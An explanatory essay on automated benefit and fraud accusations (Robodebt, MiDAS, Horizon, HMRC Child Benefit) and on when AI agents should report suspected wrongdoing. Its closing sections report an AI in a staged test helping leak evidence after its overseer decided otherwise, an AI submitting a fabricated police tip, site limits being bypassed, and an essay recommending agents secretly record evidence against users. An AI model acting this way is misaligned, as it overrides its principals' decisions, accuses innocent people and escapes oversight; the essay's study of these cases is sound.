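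The auditor would need to check more than whether the file contains a second piece of evidence. One option is to apply the sensitivity test by checking whether the evidence would probably be different if the suspect were an innocent look-alike. A witness's choice from a line-up often fails this test, as does an officer's comparison of the photographs, because both rely on the same resemblance. A suspect's fingerprint on a forged cheque passes because an innocent look-alike would be unlikely to have left it.

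### The case for using matches as leads

A match that is only 20% likely to be right can still be very useful. If any of a million men could have committed a crime, the odds of guilt for each start at 1 to 999,999. A match that raises one man's odds to 1 to 4, or 20%, has a likelihood ratio of about 250,000. It gives detectives with no other leads a name to check, and on average they will find one culprit for every five such candidates they check.

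In the live trial in Western Australia, police also found people they had been seeking for a long time. In July 2026, officers arrested a woman in a shopping centre car park on a warrant that had been outstanding for 426 days, and a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court over child sex offences. The system also helped police find 10 people for welfare checks. The published figures include no comparison with ordinary patrols, so they do not show how many of these people officers would have found anyway.

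A lead from a database search can require little further investigation. Raising the probability from 20% to the 91% threshold in the detention example requires further evidence with a combined ratio of 40. Suppose phone records place the candidate in the right town, which is true of every culprit but only one in ten innocent candidates from a national database. That ratio of 10 raises the probability to 71%. If his car also matches the one in the footage, as it would for 80% of culprits and 10% of innocent candidates who were in town, the ratio of 8 raises the probability to about 95%. If the phone records instead place him 400 miles away, the police can move on to the next candidate without arresting anyone.

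## Who has to prove what when records do not match

When records do not match, benefits agencies often leave the accused person to search for evidence that might clear her, and treat the accusation as proven if she finds nothing. Detectives do that search themselves when they check a suspect's phone records.

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim. The party that bears it loses if the evidence falls short of the threshold, which sets how sure the decision-maker must be. Lawyers also speak of an evidential burden, a lighter duty to produce enough evidence to put a point in dispute. An agency that accuses Ruth, the invented claimant, of fraud has the burden of proof. If she replies that her March payment was holiday pay, she may have to support this with a payslip or her employer's phone number, but the agency must still prove the fraud.

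Automation can reverse the burden of proof without any change in the law. The mismatch in Ruth's records made fraud about 15% likely, and her silence would raise that to about 17.5%. An agency that must show fraud to be more likely than not would lose on this evidence. But if its program treats the mismatch as proof of fraud unless she disproves it by a deadline, the agency wins if she doesn't respond. The official threshold is still 50%, but for anyone who doesn't answer, it is effectively 17.5% or less. By the cost formula, that treats a wrongful finding as only about a fifth as bad as a missed fraud. A programmer can cause this reversal unintentionally when choosing what happens after the deadline passes.

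### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to the 2010-11 financial year. The Department of Human Services began it as a pilot in 2015, and later budgets expanded it, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes. The scheme worked roughly as follows:

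1. A program compared the yearly income that the tax office held for a person with the income she had reported to the department each fortnight.
2. If the two disagreed, the department asked her to confirm or correct the figures.
3. If she did not supply her earnings for each fortnight, the program divided the yearly figure evenly across the period of employment, often the whole year.
4. Where this average was higher than the income she had reported, the department treated the difference as undeclared and calculated a debt.

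Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year. In the other 13 she earns nothing, claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings she reported | No claim | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
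| Apparent undeclared earnings | None | A$1,000 |

She seems to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (invented rules, but typical in form), an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced it by A$450. The program therefore calculates a debt of 13 fortnights × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging also understates her earnings in the other half of the year, but this does not offset the first error because she claimed no benefit then. The two errors would cancel out only for someone who claimed all year, under a benefit that fell by the same amount for every dollar earned. Almost anyone who works for part of a year and claims for the rest will show a mismatch, whether or not they reported honestly, so a mismatch is very weak evidence of misreporting, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

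Peter Whiteford, a policy professor who gave expert evidence to the Commission, explained on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. This is especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he warned about the method in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that".

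Claimants had to disprove these debts, often by finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department had the power to demand the same documents itself, and that the law required it to use each person's actual earnings in each fortnight. The scheme shifted the work of asking employers from the department to claimants, who had no power to make a former employer reply.

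Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ, an Australian law magazine, the Department of Social Services repeatedly told its sister department in January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned such a change might be needed. But the proposal that later went to Cabinet did not disclose the use of averaging, and the Commission found the proposal misleading.

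Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She had also heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a summary by DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry. The scheme lasted until a claimant, Deanna Amato, sued and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid. The government later refunded or cancelled hundreds of thousands of debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

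### MiDAS and the meaning of silence

A claimant who ignored a Robodebt letter could end up with a false debt, while one who ignored a questionnaire from MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment benefits program, could be found to have committed fraud.

The state later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. It reversed 85% of the roughly 40,000 that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of the roughly 22,600 that involved staff. In an earlier review of about 22,400 automated findings, it had reversed 93%. Some claimants whose findings were reversed had still been overpaid, but through an honest mistake. A 44% reversal rate is still far too high for findings of deliberate fraud, so involving staff did not restore the burden of proof to the agency.

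In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The state agreed that year to settle the case for $20 million, seven years after the agency switched off the automatic findings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

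Dutch parents received childcare allowance in advance and settled the exact amount with the tax authority afterwards. They had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the authority could ask them to prove they had.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the allowance covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parents should pay the other €1,200 but can prove only €1,000 of it. A proportionate correction would reduce the allowance to 90% of the €11,800 they can account for, and they would repay €180. The tax authority instead treated such parents as having no right to any allowance for that year and reclaimed the full €10,800, which is 54 times the €200 they could not prove.

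This came from the tax authority's interpretation of the law, not from any program, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that interpretation until October 2019. In one of the best-known investigations, officials stopped the allowances of roughly 300 families in 2014 because they suspected the families' childminding agency, and then made each family prove its own claim.

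From 2013 the tax authority used an algorithm to help decide whom officials checked. The model scored applications for the risk of error, and the highest-scoring ones went to staff, who were not told the reasons for a score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a factor, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. The model helps explain why the harm fell so heavily on families with foreign backgrounds. But the law, and the officials and judges who applied it, determined the size of the debts. Even with a perfectly fair model, other families would have faced the same all-or-nothing rule. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month.

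### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the British Post Office scandal, the accused had to disprove a computer system's output in criminal court. Subpostmasters run post office branches, usually as small businesses. From 1999 the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, relied on an accounting system called Horizon to accuse them of theft and fraud when it showed money missing from their branches. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. The increase could have meant that Horizon was exposing thieves who had previously escaped, or that it was producing false shortfalls. The Post Office acted on the first explanation without ruling out the second.

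Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded in 1997 that the section served "no useful purpose", and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it worked (Expert Witness Institute, 2025).

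The barrister Stephen Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that the repeal reversed the burden of proof in practice. He quotes a man who bought a fish supper at the Harbour Café in Girvan, Scotland, but whose bank statement placed him at the Harbourside Café in Devon, 450 miles away. The customer knew where he had eaten, but a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall could not tell whether an employee had stolen the money, somebody had miscounted it or the software had failed.

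Suppose 100 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal, and each theft produces a shortfall. A software fault also produces false shortfalls at 2% of the other 9,900 branches, which is 198. Only 100 of the 298 shortfalls, about a third, are thefts. A court that presumes the software is correct assumes that the fault caused none of them. An accused subpostmaster can rebut that assumption only with evidence of a fault, which is in error logs held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

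Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* describes the challenge as usually insurmountable and cites Seema Misra's trial as an example. Misra disputed Horizon's figures in 2010 and went to prison while pregnant. Lee Castleton disputed them in a civil case and went bankrupt. In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

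The presumption still applies, although the convictions no longer stand. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sought views on reform from January to April 2025. The minister, Sarah Sackman, told Computer Weekly that a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives. Members of the House of Lords have since tried to change the law. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records an amendment that would have ended the presumption in both civil and criminal cases, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 passed without it. In February 2026, another amendment proposed restoring section 69, so that prosecutors would have to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). The legal charity JUSTICE supported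 this amendment, partly because artificial intelligence and deepfakes (convincing fake recordings) are entering the courts (JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026)).

When the Lords returned to the subject in March, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, gave the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained that this left the "absurdity" in place (Parallel Parliament). In September 2026 the ministry's page still described the exercise only as a closed call for evidence, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

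Any reform will have to define which evidence it covers. The ministry wants to include evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, and exclude evidence that a device merely records. A Horizon shortfall would be covered because Horizon calculated it from thousands of entries, but a text message would not. The airline data that HMRC used against Child Benefit claimants would be harder to classify. Each booking is a recorded fact, but the conclusion that a parent has been abroad for 12 weeks comes from a program that found no return journey.

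By May 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had referred three convictions from before Horizon to the Court of Appeal, two of them based on an earlier program, Capture. The Post Office contested the appeals, although its chairman had agreed in January that legislation should overturn the Capture convictions as a group, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office objection to Capture appeals is ‘inexplicable and unconscionable’*.

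### Child Benefit and a return ticket nobody had

An agency can reverse the burden of proof even when its staff make every decision, as HMRC maintains its staff do. Before the first full rollout of HMRC's travel-data check, the Home Office had warned that its data alone could not establish where someone lived. HMRC still stopped each family's payments first, then gave them a month to prove that they lived in Britain.

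HMRC generally asked for tickets for the return journey, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. A parent who had cancelled her trip could not produce a return ticket because she had never left. Many travellers to continental Europe received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden". BBC News' *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that Eve Craven lost her payments after five days in New York with her son. In The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*, an MP complained that families had been "forced to prove their innocence".

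HMRC already had much of the proof. Its own payroll records contained evidence that 22% of the suspended claimants were working in Britain. Before stopping their payments, HMRC could have looked up everything these families knew about their employment. The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee.

Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave the Treasury Committee newer figures in a September letter. By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the families as eligible and 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible, so nine out of ten matches there were wrong. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants suspended without warning, apparently because it leaves out those whom the payroll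 search cleared.

As in the pilot, the ineligible total includes people who did not reply. It had reached 9,600 in February and fell by about 300 by July, as some families supplied evidence and HMRC reversed its decisions. These families were eligible all along, and there may be other eligible families who never asked for a review.

HMRC now searches payroll records first. Families who miss the one-month deadline lose their payments, but they get another month before HMRC decides. HMRC opened almost 4,100 enquiries under this process between March and July 2026 and had closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases, the family was ineligible. That is better than 39%, but the share may change considerably. In the first rollout, HMRC usually cleared eligible families sooner than it decided against ineligible ones, so the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% by December to 41%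 by February.

### Why agencies ask claimants for proof

An agency that had to prove every suspicion without the claimant's help would miss many wrongful payments. HMRC cannot see whether a family has moved to Spain for good or is caring for a sick grandparent there, and it would learn little by asking the airline. The family knows and can usually show it easily. HMRC considered asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, but judged it better to trouble only those flagged in the data, who were fewer than 1% of claimants.

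HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million. Its original five-year forecast was a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, well above the £3 the Treasury usually expects. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should not be deterred from trying such methods.

Criminal courts have a similar problem. A fraud trial may involve thousands of digital documents, and the UK government has warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked would slow cases down, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. A defendant could also use such a rule to delay a trial by disputing phone records that nobody seriously doubts.

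These are good reasons to ask claimants questions, but weaker reasons to stop their payments before they can answer. Paying all 9,300 ineligible families for one more month while HMRC waited for replies would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two, at the 2026-27 rates of £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. That is at most 3% of the £60 million saved, and HMRC could have reclaimed some of it, though recovering money from people abroad is difficult. In return, about 14,400 eligible families would have had a chance to answer before losing any money.

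HMRC could also have afforded more staff. Its forecast, which included some smaller schemes, assumed about £389 million in savings for £28 million in costs. If the costs had doubled and the savings had halved, it would still have recovered about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects savings below the original forecast, but the margin was still wide enough to pay for experienced staff to check payroll records.

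The argument from private knowledge doesn't justify Robodebt, because the department could have demanded the payslips from employers. It doesn't justify the Post Office's approach either, because the Post Office had better access to information about Horizon's faults than any subpostmaster. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, described a benefits claim as a cooperative investigation. Claimants must supply the facts they know, and the department must find those that are available to it. If the department fails to ask the right questions, it cannot hold the missing information against the claimant. Under that approach, Ruth would have to explain what the March payment was for, and the agency would have to check with her employer if she had lost the payslip.

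### Notice, reply and disclosure

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A government can make exceptions by law if it includes safeguards. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice extended the right to a credit score on which a lender relied heavily, so Article 22 can cover a program even when someone else makes the final decision.

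Britain has relaxed its restrictions on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows them unless they rely on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The person affected must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and have a human reconsider it. A decision counts as solely automated only if no human was meaningfully involved.

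Both versions would miss most of the cases in this section. HMRC says its staff made each suspension, Dutch officials decided to reclaim the allowances, and judges and juries convicted the subpostmasters. A right to human involvement does little to help someone when the human accusing them is relying on a bad record. Claimants therefore need protections that apply however the agency reached its decision.

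A notice should name the facts behind the suspicion. If a letter identifies a flight and its date, a mother can reply that she cancelled it. A general request to prove residence leaves her guessing which trip caused the problem. The notice should also be short enough to answer. HMRC's new opening letters have 15 to 18 questions and no longer ask for letters from schools and doctors.

When a person should get the chance to reply depends on what they could lose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments, because a family without other income might have nothing to live on while it waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later. The Court weighed how much the person stood to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and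 what that safeguard would cost the government. HMRC's case is easy by this test, because its own payroll search would have spared more than one family in five, and it later trained temporary staff to do a simpler version within weeks.

Disclosing known errors matters most when the accused cannot examine the system. Horizon's error logs would have helped subpostmasters rebut the presumption that it worked, even if they could not understand its code. A benefits agency could disclose how often its matches are wrong in each of the circumstances that cause errors. A claimant in Belfast could then point out that nine out of ten matches like hers were wrong. Fraudsters could also learn from these figures, but knowing that flights through Dublin cause errors would not help them much once HMRC had removed those cases.

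Some people never reply. They may have moved abroad and know they would lose, or they may be ill, have changed address or be unable to read the letter. An agency can't keep paying forever, so after a second letter and an attempt to phone, it may reasonably stop future payments, as long as it restores and backdates them when an eligible person comes forward. Demanding repayment requires more evidence, because the agency must show that the person was not entitled to money she has already spent. An accusation of fraud also requires evidence that she meant to deceive. If Ruth never answers, the agency could eventually stop her benefit, but it would still have to phone her employer before demanding the money back or accusing her of fraud.

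## When an AI system should report a suspicion

An AI agent with access to email can accuse someone even when nobody has asked it to investigate. Suppose a building firm uses an agent to match invoices with payments, and the agent finds twelve payments to a supplier with no address. The supplier may be a fake company that a manager set up to steal from the firm, or a man with a van who clears rubble every month.

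The agent could email the police on its own initiative, or it could ask the firm's finance director, who may recognise the supplier's name at once. Asking the finance director requires very little evidence, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. A mistaken email to the police could start a criminal investigation of an innocent manager.

Companies that run chatbots also report their own users. A program flags a conversation, and employees read it and decide whether to tell the police. The user usually doesn't know about the review and can't explain what the messages meant.

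Research on whistleblowing by AI agents can blur the difference between telling an employer and telling the authorities. Agrawal and colleagues built WhistleBench, a set of tests that measures how likely a language model is to blow the whistle. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that WhistleBench's definition of whistleblowing covers any attempt to send information outside the conversation without the user's instruction or approval. This includes emails to the firm's own auditors, a government agency or a newspaper, so an overall rate can't show how often a model would go to the police.

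### Tests with invented wrongdoing

Most of what is known about agents that report people comes from staged scenarios. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes one that Anthropic published. The researchers placed the company's model Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, on a fictional safety team at Anthropic. They gave it access to staff messages and research files, and told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

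Atlas came across conflicting results in a safety test of a model the company was about to release. It told the team, then emailed a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Atlas said it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

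Conflicting results are ambiguous evidence, because a model can fail a safety test when the test itself is faulty. The fictional chief executive might have been hiding a danger or might have known why the bad result was wrong. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called the behaviour "AI out of control" even if its motives were ethical, and asked who would be accountable for the leak. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic may have an incentive to present language models as dangerous. The instruction to do the right thing could also have made a leak more likely than it would be in an ordinary office.

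Anthropic has also reported on whistleblowing in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its published account of how the model performed in tests. According to the card, whistleblowing occurred only in scenarios where the model worked for an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of such reporting, quotes this in a footnote. Anthropic calls the behaviour unintended and advises against giving these models powerful tools where they may see what a reasonable person could take for evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

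The finding is reassuring only if the tests also included innocent organisations that looked guilty. Suppose researchers write scenarios about pairs of firms with the same suspicious payments. One firm is guilty, and the other's files contain an innocent explanation that the agent would find if it looked. If the agent reports 60% of the guilty firms and 20% of the innocent ones, its report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If one in ten firms with such payments is guilty, a firm that the agent reports is only 25% likely to be guilty. A test that used only guilty firms could not reveal this, because it would not measure how often the agent reports innocent ones.

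None of these accounts gives a rate of false accusations. *AIs as Whistleblowers* lists tests of whether models report appropriately as future work, and raises the question of whether researchers can agree on which reports are appropriate. Researchers could agree on this in paired scenarios, because they would decide in advance which firms were guilty.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

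On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police, although it had not formed a suspicion about anyone. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One of the pages described the murder and had a form for tips.

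The model wrote in its tip that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

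Haiku 4.5 fabricated the sighting in its tip, since a language model cannot have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. It apparently did so to complete a form. An agent that commits to a hypothesis too early reads too much into the evidence it has, but Haiku 4.5 had no evidence. A rule that a model must be 95% sure before it accuses anyone would probably not have prevented the tip, because the model was not working out whether anyone was guilty.

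The website's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, although they had not noticed the tip in their own records. A false tip with a name and a working telephone number might have reached the unit.

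Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the impact of the cases the company found as minimal. Anthropic has since stopped running some tests, moved others offline and restricted the tools its models use to read web pages. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for internal evaluations. These measures suit the problem because they limit what a model can send, whatever its reasons. The US government also announced that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents.

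### The argument against reporting on its own initiative

In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its general-access models to behave, Anthropic imagines that Claude discovers a massive financial fraud while working for the business that is committing it. The fraud will harm thousands of people. Anthropic admits that the case for intervening seems compelling, but argues for caution:

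1. An agent often sees only part of the situation. It may not know of a legitimate reason for a suspicious payment, or that someone is already looking into it.
2. It cannot always check the facts, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it.
3. The same model works in many conversations, so it may repeat a mistake. Its actions also carry different legal and institutional weight from a person's.
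4. A series of plausible steps can lead it to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on.
5. It should therefore normally raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue. It should act independently only when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high.

Another reason, given by Slavkovik and colleagues, is that few rules or institutions exist for reports by machines. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but it is unclear whether it also protects someone who delegates the reporting to an AI agent. Nobody has settled who is liable if the agent is wrong. The Philadelphia police had a form for human witnesses and a spam filter, but no procedure for a report from a machine.

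People also work with partial context. A new bookkeeper may not know who clears the rubble either, but she can ask, and so can an agent with email. Limited context is therefore a good reason for the agent to ask before it accuses anyone, and it matters less once the agent has an answer it can check.

Planted evidence is a more serious problem. Employees at Anthropic have repeatedly cheated a Claude-based program that runs vending machines in the company's offices. One got $200 by falsely claiming that the program had promised a discount, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. A program that accepts a false claim about a discount might also accept a forged memo.

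Suppose one firm in 1,000 is committing fraud, and half of the fraudulent firms have an incriminating memo in their files. One honest firm in 10,000 has a memo that looks just as incriminating because of a misunderstanding. The memo has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000, so a firm with one is about 83% likely to be guilty. Now suppose that in one honest firm in 1,000, a rival or an angry employee plants a forged memo for the AI agent to find. The ratio falls to 0.5 / 0.0011, or about 455, and the probability of guilt falls to 31%. Forgery will become more tempting once people know that agents report what they read.

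Using AI agents at scale multiplies missed frauds as well as false accusations, so scale alone doesn't explain why most reports would be wrong. Most would be wrong because serious fraud is rare. Suppose agents process ten million sets of accounts, one in 10,000 of which contains serious fraud. If they report 90% of the frauds and only 0.1% of the honest accounts, they send 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. Scale still matters because investigators who receive about 11,000 reports may not have time to find the 900 correct ones.

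The evidence on lock-in supports the warning about plausible steps, at least for an agent that commits to a suspicion in its first few lines.

All these reasons are much weaker when the agent only tells someone inside the firm. The finance director has the missing context, can check the original documents and will do little damage if the suspicion is wrong. Anthropic adds that an agent should ideally raise concerns before it starts a task, because stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never starting. For example, an agent that abandons a payroll run over a suspicious entry could leave half the staff unpaid. Anthropic also says the restrictions respond to present circumstances, and it expects to give Claude more latitude as tools for verifying and sharing information improve.

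### The case for training agents to report

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies give the agents they use internally a channel for reporting misconduct, and train them to use it. As agents take over more of the companies' research, employees may no longer understand the work well enough to notice a theft or a breach of safety rules. Agents will still see the evidence, because they read the files, messages and logs. Human whistleblowers also risk their careers. Telling the user who assigned the task won't work if that user is the wrongdoer or might warn the wrongdoer.

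In one of the essay's examples, an agent notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases, with the note "remove flaky tests". A flaky test passes or fails unpredictably, so removing one can be legitimate, but it could also hide a failure. A badly trained agent would report the change at once, but a well-trained agent would first look up its history, see that two senior engineers had approved it and that better tests had replaced the old ones, and file no report. These checks take little effort and could change the decision, so skipping them would be premature closure.

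The advice in another example is harder to accept. The agent discovers that its user has asked it to leave a failed test out of an incident report, soften a passage about dangerous behaviour and prepare audit talking points that contradict the company's own data. The essay recommends that the agent say nothing, complete the current task and record the evidence where the user cannot see it. Secrecy makes sense if the user is guilty, but it denies an innocent user the chance to explain herself, so the people who receive the report would have to hear her side before acting against her.

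The essay also acknowledges that agents could produce so many false reports that reviewers miss the real ones, and that employees could use the channel to damage colleagues. A hidden workspace might also help a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers' aims, conceal its plans, so the essay would keep the workspace open to monitors. It recommends acting on the reports as little as possible until someone has measured how reliable they are.

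The proposal depends on whether developers can train a model to report when it should and otherwise stay silent. The essay argues that this is likely because nobody has yet tried to optimise the behaviour, which so far has appeared only by accident. That is a reason to try such training, but it doesn't show how many false reports a trained model would still make.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose rules for screening what an agent reports about the company that made or deployed it. The report must be coherent, and no reliable evidence may contradict it. The agent would use authorised channels, going first to the company's compliance staff. It would go to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter is urgent or the compliance staff fail to act.

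This screening is too weak to support a finding. In the invented case of Ruth, the benefit claimant, the wage mismatch was coherent, and nothing in her file contradicted it until somebody phoned her employer. An accusation can easily go uncontradicted if nobody has looked for evidence against it. A stricter rule would require the report to state which innocent explanations the agent had and had not checked.

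The researchers treat reports about users separately, partly to avoid what they call "random snitching". They discuss a smart speaker that overhears people planning a terrorist attack, and a smart house that calls the police because it detects marijuana smoke from a teenager's room. They favour very strong privacy in the home and want governments to decide what household devices may report. The consequences of a mistake differ enormously between these examples, so one rule is unlikely to suit both.

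### What silence costs

An agent that never does more than raise a concern will sometimes let a fraud continue, and the victims can fairly object. The cost-based threshold can take their losses into account, as long as it is set by comparing all the available responses.

Suppose an undetected fraud does 100 units of harm, a false report to a regulator does 20, and a false alarm to the firm's compliance office does 1. Telling the compliance office prevents 60% of the harm from a real fraud, and telling the regulator prevents 90%. The table shows the expected harm of each response.

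| Probability of fraud | Say nothing | Tell the compliance office | Tell the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 20.5 | 15.0 |

On these figures, the agent should tell the compliance office once the probability of fraud exceeds about 1.6%, and should go straight to the regulator only above about 39%. If the compliance office is helping to hide the fraud, so that telling it prevents only 10% of the harm, the threshold for going to the regulator falls to about 19%.

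To use this calculation, an agent needs reliable estimates of how likely its suspicion is to be correct and whether people inside the firm are complicit, and it may have neither. A model's stated confidence can be far higher than its accuracy, and an agent that has already settled on fraud may take any disagreement as a sign of complicity. In the test with Claude Opus 4.5, the chief executive's refusal to stop the release was consistent with both a cover-up and an honest difference of opinion.

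Anthropic accepts that its approach will sometimes have bad results. For example, its absolute rules forbid Claude to help with a biological weapons attack but do not require it to prevent one. Anthropic writes that this has "unattractive implications in some cases" and that it accepts them for the sake of predictability. An independent channel that employees cannot block would reduce the harm, because the agent could report a compromised compliance office without having to choose between staying silent and going to the police.

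### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over several days. An automated system flagged her messages and passed them to human reviewers. About a dozen employees then discussed them, according to Arutz Sheva's *חודשים לפני הירי בקנדה*. Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it and banned her account.

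In the case of the Canada shooting suspect, OpenAI applied its rule of reporting a user only if there is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that OpenAI weighs the danger of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

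On 10 February 2026, the police found Van Rootselaar, aged 18, dead at the scene of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They named her as the suspect, and early reports put the toll at eight dead and at least 25 injured.

Outsiders could not tell whether the employees who wanted to call the police were right. OpenAI had not published the messages, so outsiders could not judge how alarming they were in June 2025, and nobody knew how many other users had written similar things and harmed no one. OpenAI later changed its own judgement. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the company wrote to Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that it would refer the account to the police if it discovered the messages today.

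The requirement that a risk be imminent seems to have been the weakest part of the old rule. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so the danger may not have been imminent when the employees discussed it. A person who plans slowly can be just as dangerous as one who plans to act tomorrow, and the police have more time to stop them. OpenAI's letter describes more flexible criteria for reporting users who do not mention a target, a method or a date. Mental health and behavioural specialists now help review difficult cases.

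The ban did little to protect anyone, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only later. The company has promised to get better at detecting users who return after a ban and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

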